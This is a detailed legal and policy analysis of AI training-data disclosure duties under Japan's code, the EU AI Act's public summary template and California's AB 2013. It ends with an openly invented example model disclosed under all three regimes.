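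The specimen company's answer on pirate sites is largely reactive, because the company excludes a site after someone has reported it. Some respondents wanted companies to disclose whether they had crawled such sites at all, because the phrase "work to avoid" leaves that unclear. The association asked public bodies to compile a list of these sites and send it to developers. Small companies could use the list, and rights holders could ask why a developer was still crawling a listed site.

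Respondents' demands on logs ranged from deleting the measure to keeping records permanently. The code sets no minimum retention period. It cites government guidelines under which companies keep logs within reasonable limits, considering factors such as the logs' value for establishing liability. If "the duration of use" means the model's time in service, a company could delete the logs when it retires the model, even though someone might sue over its output a year later. How long a company keeps logs also affects Principles 2 and 3, because without them it may be unable to answer questions about a web address.

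Critics complained that watermarking technology was immature and watermarks were easy to remove, but commercial broadcasters supported them as a defence against fake news footage, citing a false video of cracks in the Tottori sand dunes that circulated after an earthquake. The words "as far as possible" allow for a company that has tried watermarking and found that it does not work for its kind of output, such as plain text.

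Companies working in English should check the Japanese text, because the English versions are provisional translations and some passages are misleading. The worst is in the third measure, where the English reads as though AI companies should set up paywalls. In the Japanese text that the Cabinet Office (内閣府) put to the panel a week before adoption, they should use crawlers that respect other people's paywalls. The English also describes sensitive information as "including" trade secrets and safety or security information, which leaves the category open, while the Japanese limits it to those things. In the specimens, the English gives the purpose of synthetic data as "enhanced security", but the Cabinet Office's Japanese version has 安全性強化, "strengthening safety". For a language model, this suggests training it to refuse harmful requests more than protecting it from hackers.

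### Objections to Principle 1

Industry's main complaint was that the disclosures would give away know-how. In its submission to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), the Japan Internet Providers Association argued that the choice of architecture is itself valuable intellectual property and that even an outline could help competitors copy a system. It also feared that rivals would use information about who licenses whose model as sales leads.

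The specimens resolve most of this. A competitor learns nothing useful from the words "Transformer architecture", and a company that wants to keep its supplier's name private can adapt the one specimen explanation, which cites a confidentiality clause and the relationship's importance to the business. The government also narrowed the draft passage the association had quoted, on parameter settings, including "reasoning processes and grounds for judgment". The final version covers only training methods and the like.

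Furukawa doubted that ordinary readers would know the difference between a Transformer and an LSTM, an older network design, and said that the 11 startups he spoke for could not draw any conclusion about intellectual property from it. He was right about architecture. It doesn't help an illustrator find out whether a model learned from her drawings, and a more detailed answer would expose the company without helping her much more. She does need the model's name and version, though, to know which data entries apply.

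Industry made a similar but much weaker argument against disclosing crawler names. The Japan Association of New Economy's *Submission of Comments on the Cabinet Office's Draft "Principles and Code* (2026) called for the government to delete crawler identifiers or let companies withhold them, because they could reveal competitive information and create security risks. One respondent to the consultation worried that website operators would learn who had collected which data. The newspaper publishers replied that they needed the names to set robots.txt and gather evidence, and that a company facing real harm could explain why it withheld them. They had already seen crawlers that did not follow their instructions or hid their names. The publishers have the better case, since website operators have an obvious interest in knowing whose crawler is taking their pages. A crawler that identifies itself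 accurately already sends its name on every visit, so the disclosure mainly adds the link between that name and a company.

The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association objected that even a low-risk business would have to check its page for trade secrets, and that the burden would fall most heavily on companies that took the code seriously. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, asked whether those companies could use the disclosure to advertise their low risk. The association agreed that they could, but said they could already do so under existing government guidelines. The amount of work depends on the level of detail required, and one respondent to the consultation said companies could manage most items at the level of detail in the specimens.

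Several companies and groups wanted reports they already publish to count toward the code's disclosure. The New Economy association suggested corporate governance reports, and others mentioned model cards and the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7. The final code has no general provision for substituting such reports. A company can still reuse the material, since many of the sample answers are little more than a link to another page.

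Rights holders wanted far more detail. IFPI, the international record industry federation, asked that companies identify each item of training data, give the address it came from unless they had trained on the whole domain, and state when they collected it. Its Japanese counterpart, speaking for IFPI, said that large technology companies already provided such information. The speaker declined to name any when Okada asked for examples, so it is hard to know how common the practice is or whether companies that don't license music do this too.

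Others asked for comparable, machine-readable entries, or at least a template for the minimum information. Open-source developers resisted, fearing that the specimens would become a compulsory checklist in practice. The government settled on common headings without fixed answers, and expects disclosures to become standardised as more companies publish them. Readers can therefore view two companies' pages side by side, but one may list its datasets while the other writes "Conducted". Software cannot reliably compare such free text across the whole public list.

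Companies that choose to explain have even less guidance. At the August meeting, a panel member pointed out that the only sample explanation was the one about the supplier's name, and asked for more. The secretariat said it would be difficult to add any immediately, but that it would work on this through its planned FAQ.

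## Filling in the EU's public summary of training content

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to fill in a form with tick boxes, size bands and numerical thresholds, whereas Japan gives companies headings and sample answers. The European Commission published the form and its instructions as the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

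### How much detail the AI Act requires

Article 53(1)(d) requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" the model. Recital 107 adds that this summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The recital's examples show how a summary can meet both descriptions. A provider lists its main datasets, "such as large private or public databases", and explains its other sources in a narrative. It therefore has to account for all its data, though only some of it in detail. Under the recital, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights, while taking account of trade secrets.

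The European Commission concludes from the word "summary" that providers do not have to identify the individual works they used. But it requires them to list many of the websites they crawled, so that rights holders have information they can act on.

The summary covers all data used at every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone owns rights in it. Unlike Japan's code, it does not require providers to cover documents that a system retrieves when generating an answer, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), unless the model is also trained on them. The Commission acknowledges that these documents may strongly influence the output, and lets providers describe them voluntarily. A newspaper may therefore find nothing in the summary about an AI search service's daily retrieval of its articles.

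### General information

The provider first enters its name and contact details, the exact model versions, and the date each version reached the EU market. A provider based outside the EU also enters the name and contact details of its EU representative. A provider that modified someone else's model names the original model and links to that model's summary, if there is one.

The provider then ticks the types of data it used and a size band for each. The sizes are estimates of the data left after filtering.

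| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These bands are so wide that the largest text collection in the middle one is 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Hardly any language model belongs in the lowest band, because a model trained on a billion tokens would need about 17 trillion parameters to reach the EU's computing threshold, by the rule of thumb given earlier. The lowest band is mainly useful to companies that report only the data they used to modify a model.

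The provider gives one total for each type of data, across all sources. The Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, so a reader cannot calculate what share of the text came from news sites or books.

The remaining fields cover the types of content (such as fiction, press articles and source code), the languages, especially the EU's official ones, and any regional or demographic characteristics for which the provider has information readily available. The provider also gives the month in which it last acquired data, and a publisher that reserved its rights after that month did so too late to affect this model. Another field indicates whether the model keeps learning from new data after that month.

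### Public, licensed and other private datasets

Public datasets are collections that a third party compiled and offers as a free download. The Commission's examples include snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The Commission notes that these datasets may contain protected works, so a bulk download of pirated books would apparently belong under this heading too.

The provider must name and link to every "large" public dataset. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public-dataset material of any one type, such as text or images, that the provider used for training. The provider measures the dataset's size after filtering and may not split the dataset to get below the threshold.

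Because the threshold is relative, the same dataset can count as large for one provider and small for another. A collection of 100,000 novels might contain 12 billion tokens. A provider that used 8 trillion tokens of public text has a threshold of 240 billion, so it does not have to name the collection. A provider that used 300 billion tokens has a threshold of 9 billion and must name it, although the novelists have the same interest in knowing their books were used in both cases. No provider has to name more than 33 datasets for one type of data, because 34 datasets above the threshold would add up to more than the total.

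A general description is enough for smaller public datasets. It could mention the types of data, languages, collection dates, and whether the content includes personal data or copyrighted works.

The fields for licensed data are the shortest. The provider states whether it has licences from rights holders or their representatives, and ticks the types of data. The Commission justifies this by saying that rights holders already know about the agreements because they are parties to them. This is less true of a photographer whose agency licensed its whole archive than of a publisher that negotiated its own deal, and the heading expressly includes licences from collecting societies and content aggregators.

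Private datasets that a provider obtained in other ways, for example from a data broker, go under a separate heading. The provider names the main ones only if they are publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms. This seems to conflict with recital 107, which gives large private databases as an example of what a provider should list. The Commission says the rule protects confidential business information.

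### Crawled websites

For data that the provider crawled itself or had someone else crawl for it, the summary gives:

- the crawlers' names and purposes
- how they behave, for example at paywalls and when they meet a robots.txt file
- the first and last month of collection
- the kinds of websites and content
- a list of the most relevant domains

A large company lists the top 10 percent of all the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so the 1,000 limit applies if it crawled more than 20,000. A large company that crawled 30 million domains would list three million, which it can do in a downloadable file.

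That still leaves 27 million domains off the list, most of them probably small. An illustrator's portfolio site with 40 pictures is unlikely to appear. A writer whose blog is hosted on a big platform may find the platform's domain, but she still can't tell from that whether the crawler took her blog. The Commission defines an entry as the top- and second-level domain, as in "example.com". Taken literally, this would reduce a Polish site at example.com.pl to "com.pl", so a provider should list the full registered name.

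The list also leaves out websites whose pages the provider got from someone else's public dataset. A provider that took all its web pages from Common Crawl names Common Crawl and lists no domains. Rights holders can look for their sites in Common Crawl's index, but they cannot tell which pages the provider kept after filtering.

The template is unclear about how to rank domains for a model trained on several types of data. It calls for a ranking "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", where modalities are types of data such as text and video. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) objects that a provider could read this as a single combined ranking, in which the largest type of data crowds out the others. The think tank, which had drafted its own version of the template with the Mozilla Foundation, had proposed a separate calculation for each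 type. It also objects that the template does not specify a unit of measurement.

The choice of unit can change which domains are listed. An hour of video takes up as much storage as hundreds of novels, so a combined ranking by file size would favour video sites and might omit most newspapers. A ranking by tokens could do the reverse. Open Future fears that companies might rank domains by processing time or effect on performance, but the words "size of the content scraped" seem to exclude both. The safest approach is to rank the domains separately for each type of data, take the top 10 percent of each ranking, and publish the combined list with a note on the method.

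The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list.

### User data, synthetic data and everything else

The provider then states whether it trained on what people typed into its AI models, and whether it trained on data from its other services, such as email or social media. If it used data from other services, it describes those services and ticks the types of data. These fields serve data protection and competition more than copyright, since the Commission hopes they will help people and businesses understand how a company has used their data.

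Synthetic data here means the output of another AI model used directly for training. This includes output used for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, but not the use of AI to clean or label data, such as writing captions for photographs. If the model that produced the data is a general-purpose model on the market, the provider names it and links to its summary. Otherwise, the provider describes the model. It also describes that model's training data if it knows what the data was and rights holders need the information.

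Without this last requirement, a company could train an internal model on material it did not want to disclose, train its public model on that model's output, and report only "synthetic data".

The two fields are easy to mix up. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examined early summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and found that the AI company Hugging Face had omitted the field for models on the market and put the information in the next field.

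The last heading, for other sources, covers offline material, works the provider digitised itself, and data from people it paid to label examples or rate answers. A company that buys and scans printed books would describe them here.

### Opt-outs and illegal content

In the final part, the provider describes how it identified and respected rights holders' reservations against text and data mining, before and during collection. It names the opt-out protocols it followed. For third-party datasets, it names the protocols the suppliers followed, so it needs to ask them before filling in the form.

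The provider also describes in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the training data or removed it, for instance with blocklists, keywords or automated classifiers. The Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. Open Future predicts that a provider could satisfy this field with one sentence about "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". That seems right, because the instructions expressly exempt providers from disclosing details of their internal practices. A more useful answer would include which lists of pirate sites the provider blocked and when it applied them.

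### Publishing and updating the summary

A provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. The summary must appear on the provider's official website and wherever the provider distributes the model, so a provider that offers a download on Hugging Face needs a copy or link there.

If the provider trains a released model on additional data that affects the summary, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. Another few months of articles from the same news sites could probably wait for the six-month update, but a decision to start training on customers' conversations would require an earlier one.

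Models with identical summaries can share one document. If a company trains several versions of a released model, each on different extra data, each version's summary covers only its own extra data and links to the original model's summary.

Blankvoort and colleagues advise providers to write "not applicable" where a field does not apply, because a blank could also mean the company forgot the field or preferred not to answer. They also recommend using the official title, because documents with names like "data summary" are hard to find. They say links should only supplement the answers, and they marked down the Polish project SpeakLeash because its list of public datasets sent readers to separate research papers.

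### The copyright policy and the Code of Practice

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy that sets out how they will comply with EU copyright law, including how they will use state-of-the-art technology to find and obey opt-outs. The summary describes the data they used, and even a detailed one does not make up for a missing policy.

CSPLA (2024), a report for the French culture ministry, treats transparency as the shared objective of the duties to publish a training-content summary and to have a copyright policy. This fits the summary better than the policy, because the Act does not require providers to publish the policy. The Commission only encourages providers that have published a summary of their policy to link to it.

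A third document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, is voluntary. Its copyright chapter gives companies a way to show that they comply with the duty to have a copyright policy. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs. The chapter also covers complaints and the risk of infringing output. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

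| | Public summary | Copyright policy | Code's copyright chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Article 53(1)(d) | Article 53(1)(c) | Voluntary code |
| Subject | Data used in training | Compliance with copyright law and opt-outs | Specific commitments that put the policy into practice |
| Must the company publish it? | Yes | No | No separate report |

A provider must publish a summary whether or not it signs the code, and the European Commission calls the template the "sole guidance" for that summary. The template includes a question about whether the provider has signed a code with commitments on opt-outs. Providers should say which chapters they signed, because a company can sign only part of the code. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

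### Too little detail or too much

Six days after the Commission published the template, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). They said the template would not provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used for training, and that the Commission had largely ignored the people Article 53 was meant to help.

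While the template was still being prepared, creative industries argued in a letter that without comprehensive information they could neither enforce their rights nor negotiate fair licences. The letter, *Creative cultural sectors signal profound concerns*, was published by ACT, an association of European commercial broadcasters. The template does little to help with such negotiations, because a record label learns roughly how much audio a company used and perhaps some of the websites it came from, but not which recordings. In *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the Irish lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

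Technology companies worried about confidentiality. In January 2025, the industry association CCIA Europe (2025) proposed its own template, whose first principle was that transparency "may not compromise AI model safety, trade secrets, or confidential business information". Recital 107 is less absolute, requiring only that the summary take "due account" of trade secrets. Hugging Face also trains models, but its *EU Training Data Transparency* argues that trade secrets deserve consideration, not "absolute deference".

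CCIA's principle is general, but it clearly applies to the domain list, because competitors could use the list to find good sources of data. The Commission's compromise limits this risk. A provider does not have to publish the order of the domains or the amount of data it took from each, and a list of three million names reveals little about which sites mattered most. A short list from a specialised developer could reveal more, particularly if the developer had found unusual sources.

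The European Commission says it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. It argues that the word "summary" and recital 107 justify not requiring a list of works, and this argument is strong. The law gives less support to the Commission's other choices. Article 53 does not call for bands that span a factor of 10,000, or for a bare "yes" about licences. The Commission could have required more detail on both points without requiring a list of individual works.

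Blankvoort and colleagues criticise the format more than the amount of detail. Companies' narrative answers varied so much that they were difficult to assess consistently. The researchers want more structured questions, a guide to what each field should contain, and tests of the form with the people who will use it. They would also like a field at the top showing whether the model is new or a modification, links to information required by data protection law, and a central EU website for all summaries.

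Part of the problem comes from the recital, which says the template should allow a narrative form. But the Commission could still add structured fields for dates, versions and links. It also said in 2025 that it aimed to offer the template as an online form. Such a form could check for blank fields and send the summary straight to a central website.

### Changes in 2026

The duty to publish a summary did not change in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions, according to Yicai. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the provision as of 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and neither the summary duty nor the copyright policy duty is marked.

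The template has not changed. The European Commission had said it might review the template before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but its download page shows only the version of 24 July 2025. The disputed wording on domains was therefore still in place when enforcement began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

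The European Parliament wants much more detail than a summary provides. On 10 March 2026 it adopted *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. Parliament wants the Commission to keep improving the template, but it also wants an itemised list of every copyrighted work that a company used for training. It would extend this to the works a system retrieves when answering questions, and to companies that build or run AI systems on other people's models. In its view, the mere identity of the third-party content that a company used is not a trade secret.

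Such a list would be enormous because, as the resolution notes, copyright arises automatically, without registration. Almost every blog post, photograph and product review on the web could qualify, and the developer often could not tell who owned a work or whether it was original enough for protection. A list of web addresses would be more practical, and most companies that crawl the web could produce one from their records. It would still be far longer than the word "summary" suggests, so Parliament's proposal would probably require an amendment to the Act.

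The resolution also calls for a rebuttable presumption. If a company did not meet Parliament's transparency requirements, a court would assume that it had used the claimant's work unless the company proved otherwise. This would considerably help rights holders, who now have to prove the use themselves even though most of the evidence is on the company's servers. But Parliament ties the presumption to the requirements in its resolution, not to the Commission's template. Unless legislators changed that, a company could fill in the template perfectly and still face the presumption.

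In its reply, the *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission defended the template as a "clear and uniform framework" that lets rights holders assess the use of their content. That description is too generous, given how many websites fall below the 10 percent cut-off. The Commission said it would review the template where necessary, without promising a revision, and explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rights holders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement.

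It made no commitment on the itemised list or the presumption, but it agreed to look into strengthening rights holders' position in enforcement. It was also preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive, including the data-mining exceptions, and finishing a study of a registry in which rights holders could record their opt-outs. The registry would use digital fingerprints, which identify a file by its content. A photographer could then reserve her rights in a picture wherever copies of it appeared, while a robots.txt file protects only the copy on her own website.

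## Writing the documentation California requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post documentation about a generative AI system's training data on their own websites before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. In this documentation, the developer must give a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind the system and address twelve topics.

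The words "including, but not limited to" come before both the summary and the list of topics, so a company that covers all twelve has met only the minimum. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that companies could not tell what else lawmakers expected. The risk to companies looks small, because a critic would have to fault them for omitting something the statute doesn't mention. In 2025, lawmakers made a grammatical change to this phrase in a general clean-up bill but left the twelve topics alone, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

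The statute does not direct the Attorney General or any other agency to write a template, so each company designs its own document. Mondaq reports that the first ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google varied in detail. *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the bill's first hearing, includes a warning from Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, that without set formats, companies might publish documents that only "a highly trained engineer" could use.

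### What the bill was for and how lawmakers narrowed it

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin presented AB 2013 as a consumer measure. She argued that people had good reason to ask whether AI products were better than what they replaced, and that the documentation would let them decide whether to trust a system, compare it with its competitors, or guard against its weaknesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) adds that transparency helps people find biases, deal with false outputs, and notice privacy and copyright problems.

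An industry coalition doubted that consumers would benefit, because a model trained on certain data may still perform badly at a given task. That is true, and a buyer will usually learn more from trying the product. But a description of the training data can reveal weaknesses that a short trial would miss. A clinic with many Vietnamese-speaking patients, for example, would want to know if a chatbot had learned from hardly any Vietnamese text.

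The January 2024 version of the bill, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), had five items for each dataset and one on synthetic data. Irwin expanded the list in April, and lawmakers softened it in three rounds of amendments between May and August. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) shows every version with the changes marked.

| Subject | Version of 22 April 2024 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI |
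| Level of description | "Each dataset" | "High-level summary of the datasets" |
| Number of data points | A number, or an estimate for changing datasets | General ranges allowed |
| Types of data points | A definition of each category, with sample values | Types of labels, or general characteristics |
| Copyright, trademark, patent | Whether there is protected data "requiring the purchase or licensure of the data" | Whether there is protected data |
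| Cleaning and processing | A description, with the purpose | Whether it took place, with the purpose |
| Merged datasets | Separate disclosures for the originals | No requirement |
| Dates of use | First and last | First |

The change from "each dataset" to a summary came from the Assembly committee. Its analyst reasoned that even if no single detail was proprietary, competitors could combine the details to infer precisely what data a company had used.

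The amendments ended most of the opposition. Eight Assembly members voted against the bill in May, and none did when it came back from the Senate in August. The Senate listed eleven organisations as opponents in June and three in August.

Lawmakers also weakened the bill as a tool against bias. The California Labor Federation had backed it partly because employers use AI to choose whom to hire and to evaluate staff. Much of that software scores or ranks people without generating content, so limiting the bill to generative AI excluded it. None of the twelve topics specifically covers the languages, regions or groups of people in the data, although a company can describe these under the fourth.

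A company that fine-tunes someone else's model should document the data it added, because the enacted definition of "developer" is not limited to a system's original developers. The Assembly's final analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, says the Senate amendments did limit the duty to original developers, even if a third party trained the system further, but a court would start with the enacted definition.

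### Sources, purpose, size and type

The first topic is "the sources or owners of the datasets". A company probably doesn't have to name every dataset, because lawmakers removed the words that would have required it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* finds it unclear whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. It probably wouldn't be, because the statute treats "sources" and "owners" as alternatives. That suggests a source should be about as specific as an owner, and nobody could identify either from the word "internet".

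A sensible draft would name the main datasets and suppliers and group the rest by kind. The statute has no equivalent of the EU's list of top domains, so the drafter has to decide whether to name any of the websites the company crawled itself. The statute requires the "sources or owners" of datasets, which lets a company name a photo agency without naming the photographers. Because the statute counts testing as training, a company that tests its chatbot on a published set of exam questions should list that set too.

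Second, the company describes how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. Almost any text does this for a general chatbot, so the company will tend to say that varied text helps the model handle varied requests. The description matters more for specialised products. A company selling a tool that drafts medical letters would have to explain how its collection of forum posts served that purpose.

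The third topic is the number of data points, which a company may give "in general ranges", with estimates for datasets that keep changing. The statute does not define a data point. In a photo collection, it is presumably one photograph, but in a text collection, it could be a document, a sentence or a token. A collection of 100,000 novels has 100,000 data points if the company counts books and about 12 billion if it counts tokens. Either number is defensible if the company names the unit, but means little otherwise. The statute also sets no limit on the width of a range, so "more than one billion" might pass, though readers would learn very little about a large model from it.

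The fourth topic is the types of data points. For labelled datasets, this means the types of labels, and for others, it means their "general characteristics". Language models usually learn from both unlabelled web text and, in later training, answers that people have labelled, for example as "better" or "worse". Read literally, the definition would let a company with a labelled photo collection list the labels without mentioning that the collection consists of photographs. A drafter should describe both the labels and the general characteristics of a labelled dataset.

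### Copyright, licences and personal information

Under the fifth topic, the company states whether the datasets include any data "protected by copyright, trademark, or patent" or are entirely in the public domain. This calls for a yes or no, and a company that trained its model on a large web crawl knows that the answer is yes. A cautious lawyer will want to write that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material, but that wording is reasonable only if the company doesn't know, as with a small archive of old photographs whose copyright may have expired.

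A plain "yes" also carries less risk than it might seem to. Under the April wording, a company answering yes would have come close to conceding that it needed a licence. Lawmakers removed the words about purchase and licensure in June, so a yes now covers the company's own manuals, licensed news articles and works that it copied under a claim of fair use. Readers therefore learn little from a yes, since one answer can cover all the datasets together. A company that wants to help readers would answer separately for each group of data.

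Drafters can easily mistake freely available material for public-domain material. A web page that anyone can read is usually still under copyright, and so is a photograph with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse it on certain conditions. The law's reference to patents is puzzling, because a patent protects an invention, not the document that describes it.

The sixth topic is whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets. Most large developers will have licensed some and not others, so a single answer would mislead. "Licensed" could also cover free public licences, but readers will probably assume that someone was paid. The drafter should separately list data covered by paid agreements, data under free public licences, and data the company took without any agreement.

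The seventh topic is whether the training data includes personal information, which the statute defines as California's consumer privacy act does. The definition covers anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household, such as a name, an email address or a browsing history, but it excludes much of the information that people have lawfully made public. A company that collected only public social media profiles might therefore argue that its data includes no personal information. Few consumers would expect that answer, and since Irwin wanted to inform consumers, it would be better to disclose the profiles and explain the exclusion.

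The eighth topic is aggregate consumer information, which is information about a group with individual identities removed, such as average spending by postcode. The definition excludes de-identified records of individuals, and the privacy act does not treat these as personal information either. A company could therefore properly de-identify a million customer-service conversations, train on them, and truthfully answer no to the topics on personal information and aggregate consumer information. It would still have to give the source of the conversations under the first topic.

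### Processing, dates and synthetic data

Ninth, the company states whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. Nearly every developer modifies its data, so only the purpose is informative. A specific purpose, such as "to remove duplicates, spam and sexual images of children", is more useful than "to improve quality", which would be true of almost any filter. The specific version takes no more effort to write and reveals no method.

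A company no longer has to describe the original datasets behind a merged one. If it combined a collection of pirated books with ten other text collections, it might take this to mean that it need only describe the result. That reading is risky, because the company would still have to give the "sources" of the merged dataset, which could include where it got the books.

The tenth topic is the period in which the data "were collected", with a notice if collection is continuing. This should include collection by third parties, since the statute does not limit the topic to data the developer collected itself. A company that downloaded Common Crawl's archive in 2025 would give the years in which Common Crawl gathered the pages, not the download date. Separate ranges for each source would help a publisher that blocked crawlers in 2023, while a single range for all the data, such as "2008 to the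 present", would be accurate but too broad to help.

The eleventh topic, the dates when the company first used the datasets, may be the hardest to document. Perkins Coie warns that companies may have to reconstruct records for models whose training data changed over time. The Assembly committee had recognised this problem and suggested a narrow exemption for existing systems. The June version of the bill went further, allowing developers of systems available before 2025 to rely on information reasonably available to them or, if they found none, to describe how they had searched. Lawmakers deleted this provision in August, when they limited the law to systems released since the start of 2022. The law makes no express exception for a company with incomplete records, so its best course is to give an approximate date and label it as an estimate.

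It is also unclear which use counts as the first. If a company used a dataset for the first version of its chatbot in 2022 and again for the fifth in 2026, "first used during the development" of the system could mean either year. It would be 2022 if the chatbot is one continuing service and 2026 if each version is a new system. The company can avoid the problem by giving both dates.

The last topic is whether the developer used, or continues to use, "synthetic data generation". The statute defines this as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Rewriting real web pages with a model clearly fits. Distillation fits less clearly, because the existing model's outputs need not resemble any particular seed data. A company that used distillation should still answer yes, since readers would call those outputs synthetic.

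A company that used synthetic data can simply answer yes, because the statute makes an explanation of the purpose optional. This is surprising, since the Assembly committee spent more than a page on the dangers of synthetic data, including "model collapse", in which errors build up as models learn from other models' output. Readers can't tell from a yes how much synthetic data a company used or how it checked the data, and the danger depends on both.

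### The failed bill on individual works

An illustrator can read a developer's answers on all twelve topics and still not know whether a model was trained on her drawings. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried to change this with AB 412. The first version would have given developers seven days to send a copyright owner a list of all the owner's works in the training data. In the summer of 2025, legislators postponed the bill until the following year, according to *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed the bill.

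The 2026 versions of AB 412 became gradually easier on developers. The early June version, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would still have required developers to document every registered work they knew they had used and make reasonable efforts to identify others. The version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), from later that month, replaced this duty with a requirement to search their records only when an owner asked and reply within 30 days with a list of any works they found.

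Owners could have asked about works registered with the US Copyright Office and about certain old sound recordings, normally once a quarter for each model. A developer that did not answer would have owed $1,000 for each day of delay or the owner's actual losses, whichever was higher. Bauer-Kahan later agreed to give developers 30 days to fix a violation before an owner could sue. Unlike someone using Principle 2 of Japan's code, an owner would not have needed to be in a legal dispute or preparing for one.

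One exemption would have made AB 2013 documents more valuable. It covered models trained only on datasets that third parties offer free to the public, if the developer had disclosed those datasets in its documentation. Developers of such models would have had a good reason to name them.

AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of training data, which cannot show whether a model was trained on a particular drawing, so opponents were wrong to say that it already made the new bill unnecessary. As the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out, an artist's only way to find out is to file a lawsuit, which many cannot afford. Very few people register the comments they leave on web pages with the Copyright Office, so thousands of people are unlikely to make claims over them, as opponents warned they could.

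The feasibility argument against AB 412 was better. Mullin (2026), in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, called compliance practically impossible. By late June, that claim was too strong for a developer with searchable records, but the task was still difficult. The search had to find cropped, resized and excerpted copies, and the developer could not insist on receiving a copy of the work good enough for training. A registration number does not show what a picture looks like, so the developer might have had little to compare with its data.

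It was also uncertain whether the bill would survive a court challenge. The committee thought the federal Copyright Act was unlikely to expressly bar the bill, because it would give copyright owners information but no new control over their works. The committee left open whether a court might find that the bill obstructed the Act's purposes.

On 13 August 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) listed AB 412 as held in committee. Bills that did not advance at that stage were "effectively dead", according to the *Legislative Update* newsletter from the California State Association of Counties (CSAC). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the governor's deadline for signing the session's other bills passed on 30 September, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

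## One model disclosed under all three rules

Sample-1 is an invented text-only chatbot model with 30 billion parameters. Its developer, also invented, releases it in Japan, the EU and California in November 2026 and accepts Japan's code. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training the model took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

Sample-1 learned from 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as much text as there is in 100 million novels of 120,000 tokens each. After filtering, its sources were:

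- **Its own crawl:** 7 trillion tokens from 2 million domains (registered website names, such as example.com).
- **Five public datasets:** 4 trillion tokens, made up of a web archive (3 trillion), source code (700 billion), scientific papers (190 billion), books (96 billion) and an encyclopedia (14 billion).
- **Two licensed archives:** 20 billion tokens from a news agency and 80 billion from an academic publisher.
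- **User conversations:** 200 billion tokens from an earlier chatbot.
- **Synthetic data:** 700 billion tokens from a larger model that the company has never released.

### What the company would write

The Japanese column below follows the Cabinet Office's specimen answers, and the Californian column shows what a careful company would write.

| Source | Japan | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
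| Own crawl | "Conducted"; the crawler's name, purpose and start date | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; "03/2023 to 06/2026"; kinds of websites; a file of 200,000 domains | "Public web pages our crawler has collected since March 2023. Collection continues." |
| Public datasets | The datasets' names | Names and links for three; a general description of the other two | The five names, with a size range for each |
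| Licensed archives | "Obtained through license agreement" | "Yes"; text | "Licensed from" the news agency and the publisher, by name |
| User conversations | "Conversations with users of our chatbot" | "Yes"; text | "Conversations with users of our chatbot, including personal information" |
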